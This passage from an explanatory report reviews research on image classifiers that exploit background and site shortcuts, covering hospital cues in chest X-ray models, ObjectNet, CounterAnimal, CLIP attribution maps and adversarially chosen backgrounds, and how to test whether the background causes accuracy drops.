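A network can easily learn this cue. When the team trained one to identify the hospital, it was correct on 99.95% of NIH pictures and 99.98% of Mount Sinai pictures. It could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 pictures. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Even a model built for one hospital could therefore use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

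Covering the left-right markers would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The team divided the network's last feature map into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH picture with at least 95% certainty. This suggests that the evidence was spread across the image, including the lungs, although it doesn't mean that 36 separate patches each contained a cue, because features at that depth also draw on neighbouring parts of the picture. A hospital test therefore measures dependence on the site as a whole, not only on the background.

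Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models use this cue by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% Mount Sinai, 1% NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
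| 9.9% Mount Sinai, 0.1% NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% Mount Sinai, 9% NIH | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% Mount Sinai, 9.9% NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the pooled test. Their Indiana scores were lower whenever the rates were unequal. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because the team directly varied how strongly hospital and diagnosis were linked. How much this hurt performance in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

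### COVID-19 models and the edges of the picture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, largely from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. When they tested the resulting networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

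They also trained networks on the Spanish pictures, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, and expected better results. These networks also did badly on the first dataset. The positive and negative pictures still came from separate collections, made at different times and partly at different hospitals.

The team checked two other possible causes of this drop. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy, so the size of the model did not explain it. The datasets also differed in what "positive" meant, because pictures in publications tend to show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. Counting a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

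The researchers first used attribution maps to look for cues. The maps highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited X-rays to test whether these features affected the output. When they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative one and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the disturbance from editing can't explain the change. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, also raised the odds. These edits show that the markers and shoulders affected the output for particular X-rays, but not what share of errors such cues cause.

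The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, reported.

A good score at a new hospital would not have shown that the networks avoided shortcuts either, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or back, at hospitals absent from training. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network can use it and still score well. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital in a study and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

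### Diagnosis with the lungs hidden

Hiding the lungs tests more directly whether the rest of the picture is enough for a network to detect disease. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection from which DeGrave and colleagues took their negative pictures. They trained separate networks to detect five conditions from whole pictures, pictures without the lungs and pictures of the lungs alone. They removed the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle that also covered the heart and hid the lungs' shape.

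Even with the rectangle, the AUC was at least 0.74 for every condition when the network had trained on pictures with the same mask. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. It did worse than the image networks in every case, so the networks were using more than those three facts. Networks trained on whole pictures did better with the lungs removed than with only the outlined lungs visible.

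Some of the remaining evidence could be medically valid. An enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid around a lung may extend beyond the mask. To check this, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the pictures. In those without lungs, the resident identified only 2 of 35 instances of the conditions, one of them an enlarged heart. The check was small and used only one reader, but it supports the view that the networks relied on cues that doctors don't use.

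The networks trained on pictures without lungs also did poorly on NIH pictures, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. That would be expected if their cues were specific to the Spanish collection. However, the NIH pictures were whole, unlike those used to train these networks. Networks trained on whole pictures scored only 0.56 to 0.72.

The opposite test keeps the lungs and hides the rest. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), masks that closely followed the lungs lowered scores for both networks tested. A looser mask, which extended the lung area by 50 pixels, did not significantly change the overall AUC of one network, a ResNet-50. Sourget and colleagues likewise had to extend their lung masks by about 50 pixels before scores came close to those on whole images. The strip around the lungs evidently matters, but it contains parts of the heart and chest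 wall as well as possible shortcuts, and neither result shows which of these the scores depended on.

A network can also pass a masking test and still use a shortcut inside the object region. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise by the proportions of the optic disc at the back of the eye. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 or lower, which is close to chance, as expected. But when the team enlarged the visible area around the disc in pictures of only one class, the scores changed sharply. This suggests that the networks may have relied on the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

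### Separating the background from other differences

Sites differ in several ways besides the background, and each needs its own control.

| Difference between sites | Control |
|---|---|
| Frequency of each species or disease | Give all sites the same frequencies in training, and score each site separately |
| Labelling | Label the pictures from all sites by one rule |
| Difficulty of the pictures | Test a model that trained at none of the sites |
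| Lighting and season | Compare pictures from the same hours and months |
| Camera or scanner | Check whether sharpness or contrast alone predicts the label |

Differences in labelling can reverse a result. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. (The starting values differ because the sites recorded different conditions.) It probably rose in Hanoi because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. A network can therefore score higher at a new hospital even if its answers are worse there, because fewer correct answers are marked wrong when the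 labels are more accurate.

AUC measures only how well a network ranks patients, but a hospital also needs a threshold above which the network reports a disease. With thresholds set on NIH pictures, the same network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. A new threshold might restore much of the lost accuracy. A tester who saw only the missed cases could wrongly conclude that the network no longer recognised the disease. Attribution maps didn't help identify the wrong answers.

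The scanner check in the table comes from *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, which used networks that each respond to one property of a picture. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate positive from negative X-rays, sharpness is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check tests only the data, so it can't establish whether a model trained on COVIDx uses either cue.

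Even with all these controls, the animals or patients differ between sites along with the scenery. Composite images can separate the two effects. They are fairly easy to make from camera-trap pictures, because wind and other false triggers leave many pictures of each site with no animal in them. A tester could cut out animals photographed at familiar and new sites and paste each one into empty scenes from both kinds of site, matching the time of day. If accuracy falls when the same animal is moved from a familiar scene to a new one, the scene is responsible. If accuracy falls only for animals photographed at the new sites, the cause is more likely to be their pose, distance or lighting.

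## Photographs in unusual settings and what an accuracy drop shows

Instead of cutting and pasting an object onto an unusual background, a tester can ask people to move it to an unusual place and photograph it there, or search a large collection for pictures of it in such places. These photographs have no pasted edges or mismatched light. However, the pictures with typical and unusual backgrounds show different examples of the object, so a difference in accuracy may have causes other than the background.

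### Household objects in the wrong room

To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app named an object without showing an example, then randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A box drawn over the camera's view showed how to turn the object. The team collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 people and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. About 23% of the pictures were photographs of a screen, which the team removed because they are very easy for models. It also removed pictures from workplaces where many people would have used the same backgrounds.

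The random choices break the link between an object and its usual room, but some other links remain. For example, certain objects are more likely to be in somebody's hand. The collection also contains only indoor objects that people can move safely.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Performance was 40–45% lower on ObjectNet. This drop combines the effects of background, camera angle and rotation, and the team found that each lowered accuracy. Further training on ObjectNet pictures helped only a little, which suggests that the pictures are hard because of this variation, not because of some property of phone photographs that a network could quickly adapt to.

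*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) points out that ImageNet pictures often show one object, while ObjectNet pictures often show several, and a network that names the wrong one gets no credit. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by about 20–30% compared with full pictures in his own tests, and by 10–15% compared with the original published scores. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Overall accuracy was still well below that on ImageNet, and Borji judged that many of the pictures are hard even for people. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a similar improvement from cropping for a newer family of networks.

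Removing the surroundings also enlarged the object, as it did with the camera-trap crops. Borji's result therefore shows that much of the original drop came from the surroundings or from the object's size, but not which.

Cropping has the opposite effect on ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation pictures and drew boxes around the objects that stand out. Cropping to the largest box lowered the accuracy of eight models by 5.6 to 11.0 points. This would make sense if typical scenery helps on ImageNet and unusual, cluttered scenery hurts on ObjectNet. But scoring was also stricter on crops, because a model had to name the boxed object, whereas any labelled object counted in a full picture.

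Volkov and colleagues also provide a rough indication of current performance on ObjectNet. They ran GPT-5.4 and a large version of SigLIP 2 on the 18,574 pictures. The two models gave the same label for 11,916 of them, and 91.04% of those labels matched ObjectNet's. Each model was therefore right on at least

11,916 × 0.9104 / 18,574 ≈ 58%

of the pictures, and possibly on many more.

The team used the same figures to estimate labelling errors. When the two models gave the same answer, it was counted as wrong 8.96% of the time on ObjectNet, compared with 5.30% on ImageNet pictures of the same classes with corrected labels. If the models are equally reliable on both collections, the excess comes from wrong labels, and at least 436 ObjectNet pictures are mislabelled. That assumption is doubtful because ObjectNet shows objects in strange positions, which could easily mislead both models in the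 same way.

### Animals sorted by CLIP's accuracy

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset from existing photographs. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife pictures. They removed unclear and wrongly labelled pictures by hand and sorted the rest into 14 types of background, such as snow, grass, sky and "human".

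Next, they ran a CLIP model on every picture and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard pictures. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

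The table shows results for this model (first row) and seven others. LAION-400M, DFN-2B and DataComp-1B are collections of captioned pictures from the web.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
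| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The first model's drop is inflated because the team chose the groups based on that model's failures. Every other model also did worse on the hard group, including CLIP models trained on different data, so the difference is not specific to one model. Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. More training data made little difference, but filtering the data for quality helped.

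Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP, the opposite of the usual finding. Between models with similar accuracy on the easy group, the difference in the table is only about 2 to 4 points. The test also favours the ImageNet networks, because they were trained on labelled pictures of exactly these classes and were not used to choose the groups.

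They also tested two early models that answer questions about pictures, giving them 20 possible labels for each animal. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points for MiniGPT4 and 10.0 points for LLaVA 1.5. LLaVA was right on only 40.1% of the easy pictures, so it lost a quarter of its correct answers. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost more points, 15.1, but it started from a much higher accuracy, so this was only 18% of its correct answers.

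In a separate experiment, the team further trained CLIP models on pictures in which each class had its own background colour 80% of the time. When the colours changed, the models trained with CLIP's method were no more robust than ones trained with ordinary labels, even if the training captions had named the background colour.

### Hiding the background in both groups

*SwordBench* (2026) describes the drop on CounterAnimal as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. But an animal in a tree may also be further away, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. A simple check is to hide the background in the photographs from both usual and unusual settings. If the background causes the whole difference, CLIP should then be equally accurate on both groups.

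Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, ran this check with a segmentation model that outlines every object in a picture. They put each outlined object on plain grey, cropped the picture to fit it and gave the result to a CLIP ViT-L/14. The gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. They used whichever outline gave the correct label the highest probability, but the correct label isn't available in practice. Choosing the outline without the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

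More than half the gap therefore remained without the background, and the animals in the hard group seem to be harder to recognise. The 6.5-point reduction is only a rough estimate of the background's effect. If animals in the hard group are smaller, cropping helps them more for that reason alone. But a segmentation model may draw worse outlines for animals that blend into unusual scenery, which would keep the gap too wide.

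The team also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole picture and an outline marking the region to focus on. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the background doesn't matter, because AlphaCLIP can still use the background.

### Tracing each error to a region

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find the cause of each individual error. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), makes an attribution map by hiding one region at a time:

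1. CLIP's image network divides the picture into patches and computes a set of features for each. An algorithm groups patches with similar features into regions, so that a bird might form one region and the water another.
2. The method blocks one region at every layer of the network, so that no other part of the network can draw on it.
3. It measures how much the match between the picture and the label falls. If the match is *s* for the full picture and *s_k* without region *k*, the region's importance is (*s* − *s_k*) divided by the sum of these differences over all regions.
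4. It colours each region by its importance.

To classify an error, the team made a map for the wrong label CLIP had predicted. They used a segmentation tool, GroundedSAM, to separate foreground from background, and counted the error as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. For the other errors, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the true and predicted labels look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do. Agarwal and colleagues call errors between similar-looking labels fine-grained confusions.

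On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. These errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in their groups, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusion between similar animals made up 60.4% of errors across the dataset.

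These results are good evidence that an error in the hard group need not come from a misleading background. For example, when CLIP called a jaguar a cheetah, the map marked the animal itself. The team also found that a correct answer may depend on the background. CLIP correctly named a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams, but the map mostly marked the water.

### Changing backgrounds with an image editor

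Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, in which the same object appears in many settings. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and asked an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 scenes, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. They also changed each of the resulting 33,000 pictures in eleven ways, such as flipping it, shrinking the object or showing it from another side, which brought the total to 396,000.

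Changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.78 points on average. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points for water ouzels, slugs and alligator lizards, but by little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes.

Yet the maps attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these pictures to the background. The model was wrong on 47.8% of them, so background-driven errors occurred in

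0.478 × 0.156 ≈ 7.5%

of the pictures. Even if the original photographs had produced no such errors, this would explain less than a third of the 23.78 points. The change in background apparently caused a large drop, but most of the resulting errors seemed to come from the object.

### Why the background change and the maps disagree

One possible explanation is that Emu2 changed the objects. The team told it to edit only the background, but a generative model given that instruction may still alter the foreground. Small changes to an animal's markings would produce the observed pattern of lower accuracy, maps that mark the animal, and many confusions between similar species. The large drop for alligator lizards fits this explanation, since ImageNet contains several other lizards.

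Other editing faults could have similar effects, because the drop is the difference in accuracy between untouched photographs and edited pictures. COVAR has no control like Mixed-Same in ImageNet-9. Such a control would require the editor to replace a stream with a different stream. But editing damage can't easily explain why some classes lost almost no accuracy, unless it affects some kinds of object much more than others.

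The third explanation is that the maps don't show all of the background's influence. They show the evidence for CLIP's wrong answer, but the model may have failed because it lost evidence for the right one. The invented scores below show how this can happen. They assume that a label's score is roughly an object part plus a background part, as several earlier experiments suggested. A bulbul is another small bird.

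| Scene | Label | Score from the bird | Score from the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | Water ouzel | 9.0 | 1.0 | **10.0** |
| Stream | Bulbul | 9.5 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Living room | Water ouzel | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Living room | Bulbul | 9.5 | 0.0 | **9.5** |

The model relies on the water to identify the bird correctly beside the stream, so it gets the bird wrong in the living room. Nothing in the living room contributes to the wrong answer, "bulbul", so a map for that answer marks only the bird. The method therefore counts the error as a confusion between similar species, even though the answer changed only because the background did.

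A misleading background can also go unnoticed when its contribution is small but large enough to change the answer. Suppose a jaguar's appearance adds 10.0 to the score for "jaguar" and 9.5 to the score for "cheetah", and the grassland behind it adds 1.0 to "cheetah". The model answers "cheetah", and the map attributes about 90% of that score to the animal, although the model would have answered "jaguar" without the grassland's contribution. A small contribution from the background matters most in errors between similar species, so the label "fine-grained confusion" doesn't rule out the background as a cause.

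The definition of foreground further lowers the count of background-driven errors. The team prompted GroundedSAM for the named class and "foreground objects", so that distracting objects would count as foreground. When CLIP labelled a polar bear "bucket" because of a bucket in the picture, the error counted as foreground-driven, although this report treats the bucket as background. The outlines seem accurate, with an average overlap of 0.93 (where 1 is perfect) with human-checked outlines on ImageNet pictures.

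These weaknesses also affect the CounterAnimal result. Background-driven errors could be rare in both groups even if the easy group's backgrounds were producing many correct answers. The team would need to count both the correct answers and the errors that depend on the background. The masking experiment includes both effects because it removes helpful and misleading scenery. This may partly explain why it linked a larger share of the gap to the background, although its bigger CLIP model and enlarged animals may also have contributed.

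It is unsettled which explanation matters most in COVAR. The loss of a helpful background is a likely cause of the drop for water ouzels, because CLIP was shown to use their usual setting. This explanation fits sea anemones less well, because accuracy on them barely fell when the editor moved them to deserts and living rooms. A direct check would be to cut the original and edited animals out of their pictures and test both on plain grey. Lower accuracy on the edited animals would show that the editor had damaged them.

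### Small objects and coarse maps

COVAR's other changes show that similar drops can have different apparent causes. These are the results for a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B.

| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven errors | Fine-grained confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 62.2% | 15.7% | 51.8% |
| Also flipped left to right | 61.3% | 13.5% | 56.0% |
| Also seen from another side | 30.3% | 17.1% | 36.0% |
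| Also made smaller | 32.6% | 30.2% | 31.2% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object each cut accuracy roughly in half, but only shrinking the object greatly increased the share of background-driven errors. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant beside a railway track but called it a freight car after the editor made it smaller. This agrees with the earlier composite tests, where the background gap grew as objects shrank.

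Part of the increase may come from the method. CLIP ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel picture into patches 16 pixels wide, and the map can be no finer than that. The team shrank objects by a factor of up to eight. If the factor applies to width, an animal that filled half the picture's width ends up 14 pixels wide, less than one patch. A map that marked the correct patch would still include a lot of background.

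The same problem affects a comparison between two models trained on the same data. On shrunken objects, background-driven errors made up 50.7% of errors for the model with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% for the one with 16-pixel patches. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that smaller patches help a model rely less on the background. That may be true, but larger patches also produce coarser maps, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

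### Whether attribution maps reveal unknown shortcuts

Attribution methods normally have to pass a faithfulness test. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels their map ranked highest with noise, a few at a time, until about half of each picture was gone. Accuracy fell faster than with any other method they tried, with an area under the accuracy curve of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best. So the method is good at finding regions that the model needs. Finding an unsuspected shortcut also requires a person to recognise from the map what the model is using and why that is a problem.

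Some shortcuts affect the whole picture, so a map can't mark their location. Examples are the JPEG settings in the experiment by Stojnić and colleagues and the sharpness of a scanner. A map also can't distinguish between two properties of the same region, such as the size and proportions of the optic disc in the glaucoma pictures. A tester therefore needs to follow up a map by editing the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers.

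*From What to How* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence from an attribution method, which looks inside the model. The method finds internal components of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident predictions of a class, and a person then examines what each component responds to. This uncovered more than 220 weaknesses of four kinds: spurious visual correlations, ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the picture. The study then measured how well CLIP separated true pictures of a class from pictures that contained only the misleading cue. The results show that the method can suggest new cues to test, but not how many it missed.

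### When ordinary accuracy predicts the result

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when models that do well on ordinary pictures also do well on unusual ones. In the CounterAnimal scores that Wang and colleagues published, for example, the correlation between easy and hard accuracy is 0.99 across the 15 ImageNet networks and 0.98 across the 20 CLIP models that played no part in selecting the pictures. One reading is that the hard pictures are simply more difficult and that better models will cope with them. Salaudeen and colleagues, who found wildlife pictures on which the correlation was negative, argue that a strong positive correlation can hide harmful reliance on spurious cues.

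A simple model shows why the correlation can't settle this. Let *o* be a network's accuracy from recognising the object, and let *b* be the amount that its reliance on the background adds when the scene is typical and subtracts when it isn't. Its easy accuracy is *o* + *b* and its hard accuracy is *o* − *b*. If *o* and *b* vary independently across networks, the correlation between the two accuracies is

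*r* = (Var(*o*) − Var(*b*)) / (Var(*o*) + Var(*b*)).

This formula doesn't include the average size of *b*. If the background raised every network's accuracy by 10 points on typical pictures and lowered it by 10 on untypical ones, *b* would not vary and the correlation would be exactly 1, even though each network scored 20 points lower on the untypical pictures. A correlation near 1 shows only that the networks differ much more in how well they recognise objects than in how much they rely on backgrounds. A strongly negative correlation is more informative, because it means the networks that gain most on typical pictures tend to lose most on untypical ones.

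The correlation is still useful for choosing a model. On CounterAnimal, a developer could pick the network with the highest accuracy on the easy group and expect it to be among the best on the hard group. This may not work on a collection where the networks differ more in their use of the background.

### Tests that justify blaming the background

An accuracy drop between two sets of photographs is a reason to investigate the background. To conclude that the background caused the drop, a tester needs results that the other explanations don't predict.

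| Test | Result if the background is responsible | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the scene with another of the same type | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy falls if editing does the damage |
| Move the same object to an untypical scene | Accuracy falls much further | Accuracy falls no further |
| Show the objects from both groups on plain grey | The gap closes | The gap remains if one group's objects are harder |

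The first two tests work as a pair, like Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand in ImageNet-9. The third applies to unedited collections such as CounterAnimal. Results can also be mixed, as in the masking experiment, where the gap narrowed but didn't close.

Wrong answers can add to the evidence. If a model labels the same elephant a freight car on a railway track and a camel in the desert, the scene is clearly influencing the label. A wrong label that stays the same across scenes is weaker evidence that the background has no influence, because a model that relies on a helpful background may give the same wrong answer wherever that background is missing, as with the ouzel in the invented example.

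*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes a stricter test with unedited photographs, for cases where the tester can train the classifier. The study trains a classifier on pictures of two similar CounterAnimal species, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each species shown in only one type of scene. The test includes pictures with the scenes reversed. With two labels and equal numbers of each species, accuracy should fall towards 50% if the pictures are merely hard to recognise. If accuracy on the reversed pictures is far below 50%, the classifier is using the background to choose the label.

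## Adversarially chosen backgrounds

Most of the tests so far fix the backgrounds in advance and count the model's errors. A tester can also search for backgrounds that cause errors. Researchers do this in four main ways, each of which supports a different claim.

| Procedure | What a success shows |
|---|---|
| Try every background in a fixed pool and keep the worst one for each object | At least one background in this pool misleads the model about this object |
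| Collect ordinary photographs and keep those that a model got wrong | Such photographs exist, and this model fails on them |
| Generate many plausible scenes and keep those that cause errors | A plausible scene can go with an error, even if nobody has photographed it |
| Adjust a background by optimisation until the model errs | Somebody with access to the model, or to a similar one, can construct a misleading background |

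None of these claims includes a failure rate, because the tester sets aside the backgrounds on which the model did well.

### The worst background in a fixed pool

For each object in ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background from another class that made the network answer with the background's class, such as a scene that made it label a dog "insect". They found one for 87.5% of the objects. By comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes was wrong 24.4% of the time on Mixed-Rand, where each object has only one randomly chosen background.

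They also gave each background an attack success rate. For a background *b* from class *c*, this is

ASR(*b*) = (objects from other classes that the model labels *c* on *b*) / (all objects from other classes placed on *b*).

The most effective insect scene made the network label 52% of all dogs, fish, vehicles and other non-insects as insects. A few scenes misled the network far more often than the rest, which an average over all scenes would hide. These few are the most useful ones for a developer to examine, because whatever they have in common may be the cue that the network uses.

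Some of the objects in the 87.5% may have been misclassified even without a misleading background. The nine-class ResNet-50 was wrong on about 10% of objects even in Mixed-Same, where the background suits the class. If a network labels a badly cut-out lizard "insect" on every background, the search counts that lizard as misled by the insect scenes. A search for the highest attack success rate will also pick out any scene that still contains an insect, so anyone who repeats the search with a new pool of backgrounds needs to remove such scenes first.

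### Why a worst-case figure is not a failure rate

In the earlier bird example, a model that erred on 2% of backgrounds failed at least once in 100 tries for about 87% of the birds. That share depends on how many backgrounds the tester tries. If each background independently causes an error with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error in *n* backgrounds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 2%, this is only 18% for 10 backgrounds but more than 99.9% for 500, although the model is the same.

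This illustration unrealistically assumes independence. A model is likely to misclassify a blurred or partly hidden object on many backgrounds, and two similar forest scenes are likely to mislead it about the same objects. In each row of the next table, a hypothetical model errs on 2% of all pairings of the objects with 100 backgrounds.

| How the errors are distributed | Objects with at least one error |
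|---|---|
| 2% of objects fail on every background, and the others never fail | 2% |
| 10% of objects fail on 20 backgrounds each, and the others never fail | 10% |
| Errors are independent | 87% |
| Every object fails on exactly two backgrounds | 100% |

The best insect scene misled the network on 52% of the non-insects, and all the insect scenes together misled it on 66.55%. The other scenes added only about 15 percentage points, so most of their successes must have involved objects that the best scene also misled the network on.

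A worst-case figure is easier to interpret if the tester also reports the size and source of the pool of backgrounds and the average error rate over it. The worst case matters most when someone may choose the background deliberately, for example to get a banned item past an image filter. For a camera that photographs whatever passes, the average error rate over realistic backgrounds is more relevant.

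### Photographs that a model got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to unedited photographs. They built ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 pictures from 200 ImageNet categories, in four steps:

1. They downloaded pictures that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with the category.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if any crop gave the right answer, or if either network gave the right label a confidence above 15%.
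3. They limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat and lynx, to 15 pictures.
4. They chose clear pictures by hand that showed only one of the categories.

The dragonfly set began with 81,413 downloaded pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those. The final pictures are about one in a thousand of the downloads, so a low score on them doesn't show how often a network fails on dragonflies in general. The 11% that passed the first filter isn't an error rate either, since it excludes less confident mistakes and may include mislabelled pictures.

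Networks that were not used to filter the ImageNet-A images also misclassified most of them. Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of the usual ImageNet pictures from these categories. On ImageNet-A, a DenseNet-121 scored around 2%, a ResNet-152 6.1% and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, 28.2%. The team estimates that people would score about 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several causes of errors on ImageNet-A, and background is only one of them. They found that networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, but also that networks relied too much on colour and texture or applied a visual pattern too broadly, for example by confusing tricycles with circles. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't show that a model relies on the background.

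### What cropping and zooming recover

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from the objects' surroundings in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. Volunteers drew a box around the object in each picture, and the team gave the networks only the contents of the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%, and the stronger EfficientNet-B7's rose from 38.09% to 49.29%.

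The filtering may have inflated ResNet-50's gain. It left only pictures that the model had misclassified, so any change to them could only raise its score. This effect is probably small, because a newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% on the unchanged pictures. EfficientNet-B7 was not used in the filtering and still gained 11 points.

Cropping also enlarges the object, as in the earlier camera-trap and ObjectNet experiments. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by matching the network's input size to the crop, which kept the object about the same size as before. ResNet-50 then scored 16.94%. Removing the surroundings therefore seems to account for about two thirds of its gain, and enlarging the object for the rest.

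Much of the difficulty remained after the team cropped the pictures so that objects filled about as much of the frame as they usually do in ImageNet. The new version of the collection kept only pictures whose crops ResNet-50 still got wrong. Two trained volunteers were right on 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample. The best network tested was right on 49.57% of the full set, so unusual poses, hidden parts and similar problems must explain many of the errors.

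Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. When they tried 324 combinations of scale and position on each picture, ResNet-50 classified 66.68% of the pictures correctly with at least one combination.

The second result has the pool-size problem in reverse, because giving a model many attempts makes it look better than it is. ImageNet-A has only 200 categories, so someone who guessed a different label each time would find the right one within 200 attempts, and 324 independent guesses would include it about 80% of the time. A network's answers to 324 crops of one picture vary much less than random guesses, so 66.68% doesn't mean ResNet-50 is worse than chance. But it doesn't show that ResNet-50 could label two thirds of the pictures in practice, since nobody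 would know which crop to trust.

### Scenes from an image generator

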